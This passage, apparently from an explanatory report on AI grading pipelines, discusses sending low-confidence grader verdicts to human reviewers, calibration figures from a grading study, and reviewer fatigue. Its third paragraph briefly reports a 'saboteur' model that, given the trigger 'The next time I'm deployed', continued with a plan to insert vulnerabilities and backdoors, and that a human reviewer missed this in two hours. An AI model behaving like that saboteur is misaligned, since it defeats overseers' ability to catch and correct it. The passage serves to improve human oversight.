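A pipeline could send people only the cases where its graders have low confidence. This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the graders tend to have lower confidence when they are wrong. On six of the seven rating-scale sets in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, a correct verdict from Jev had higher confidence than a wrong one 57% to 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the seventh set, the language learners' essays, the figure was 49%, so picking essays at random would have worked about as well.

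The researchers also simulated sending Jev's low-confidence cases to the other graders. With the inexpensive graders, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. People might correct more of these cases than those graders did, but if they reviewed only these cases, they would never see the confident mistakes, which the graders were especially likely to share. To find those, people would also have to read some cases that every model graded with high confidence.

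People make mistakes too, so adding a tired reviewer to a pipeline may achieve little. Even Bowman did not discover in the two hours that one saboteur, when given the words "The next time I'm deployed", continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers facing a large volume of automated work may rush and catch even fewer errors. Reviewers can also share biases, just as models can.

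The shop can also test its reviewers with planted failures. If they catch 18 of 20 in their first hour but 12 of 20 in their sixth, they should read for fewer hours at a time.
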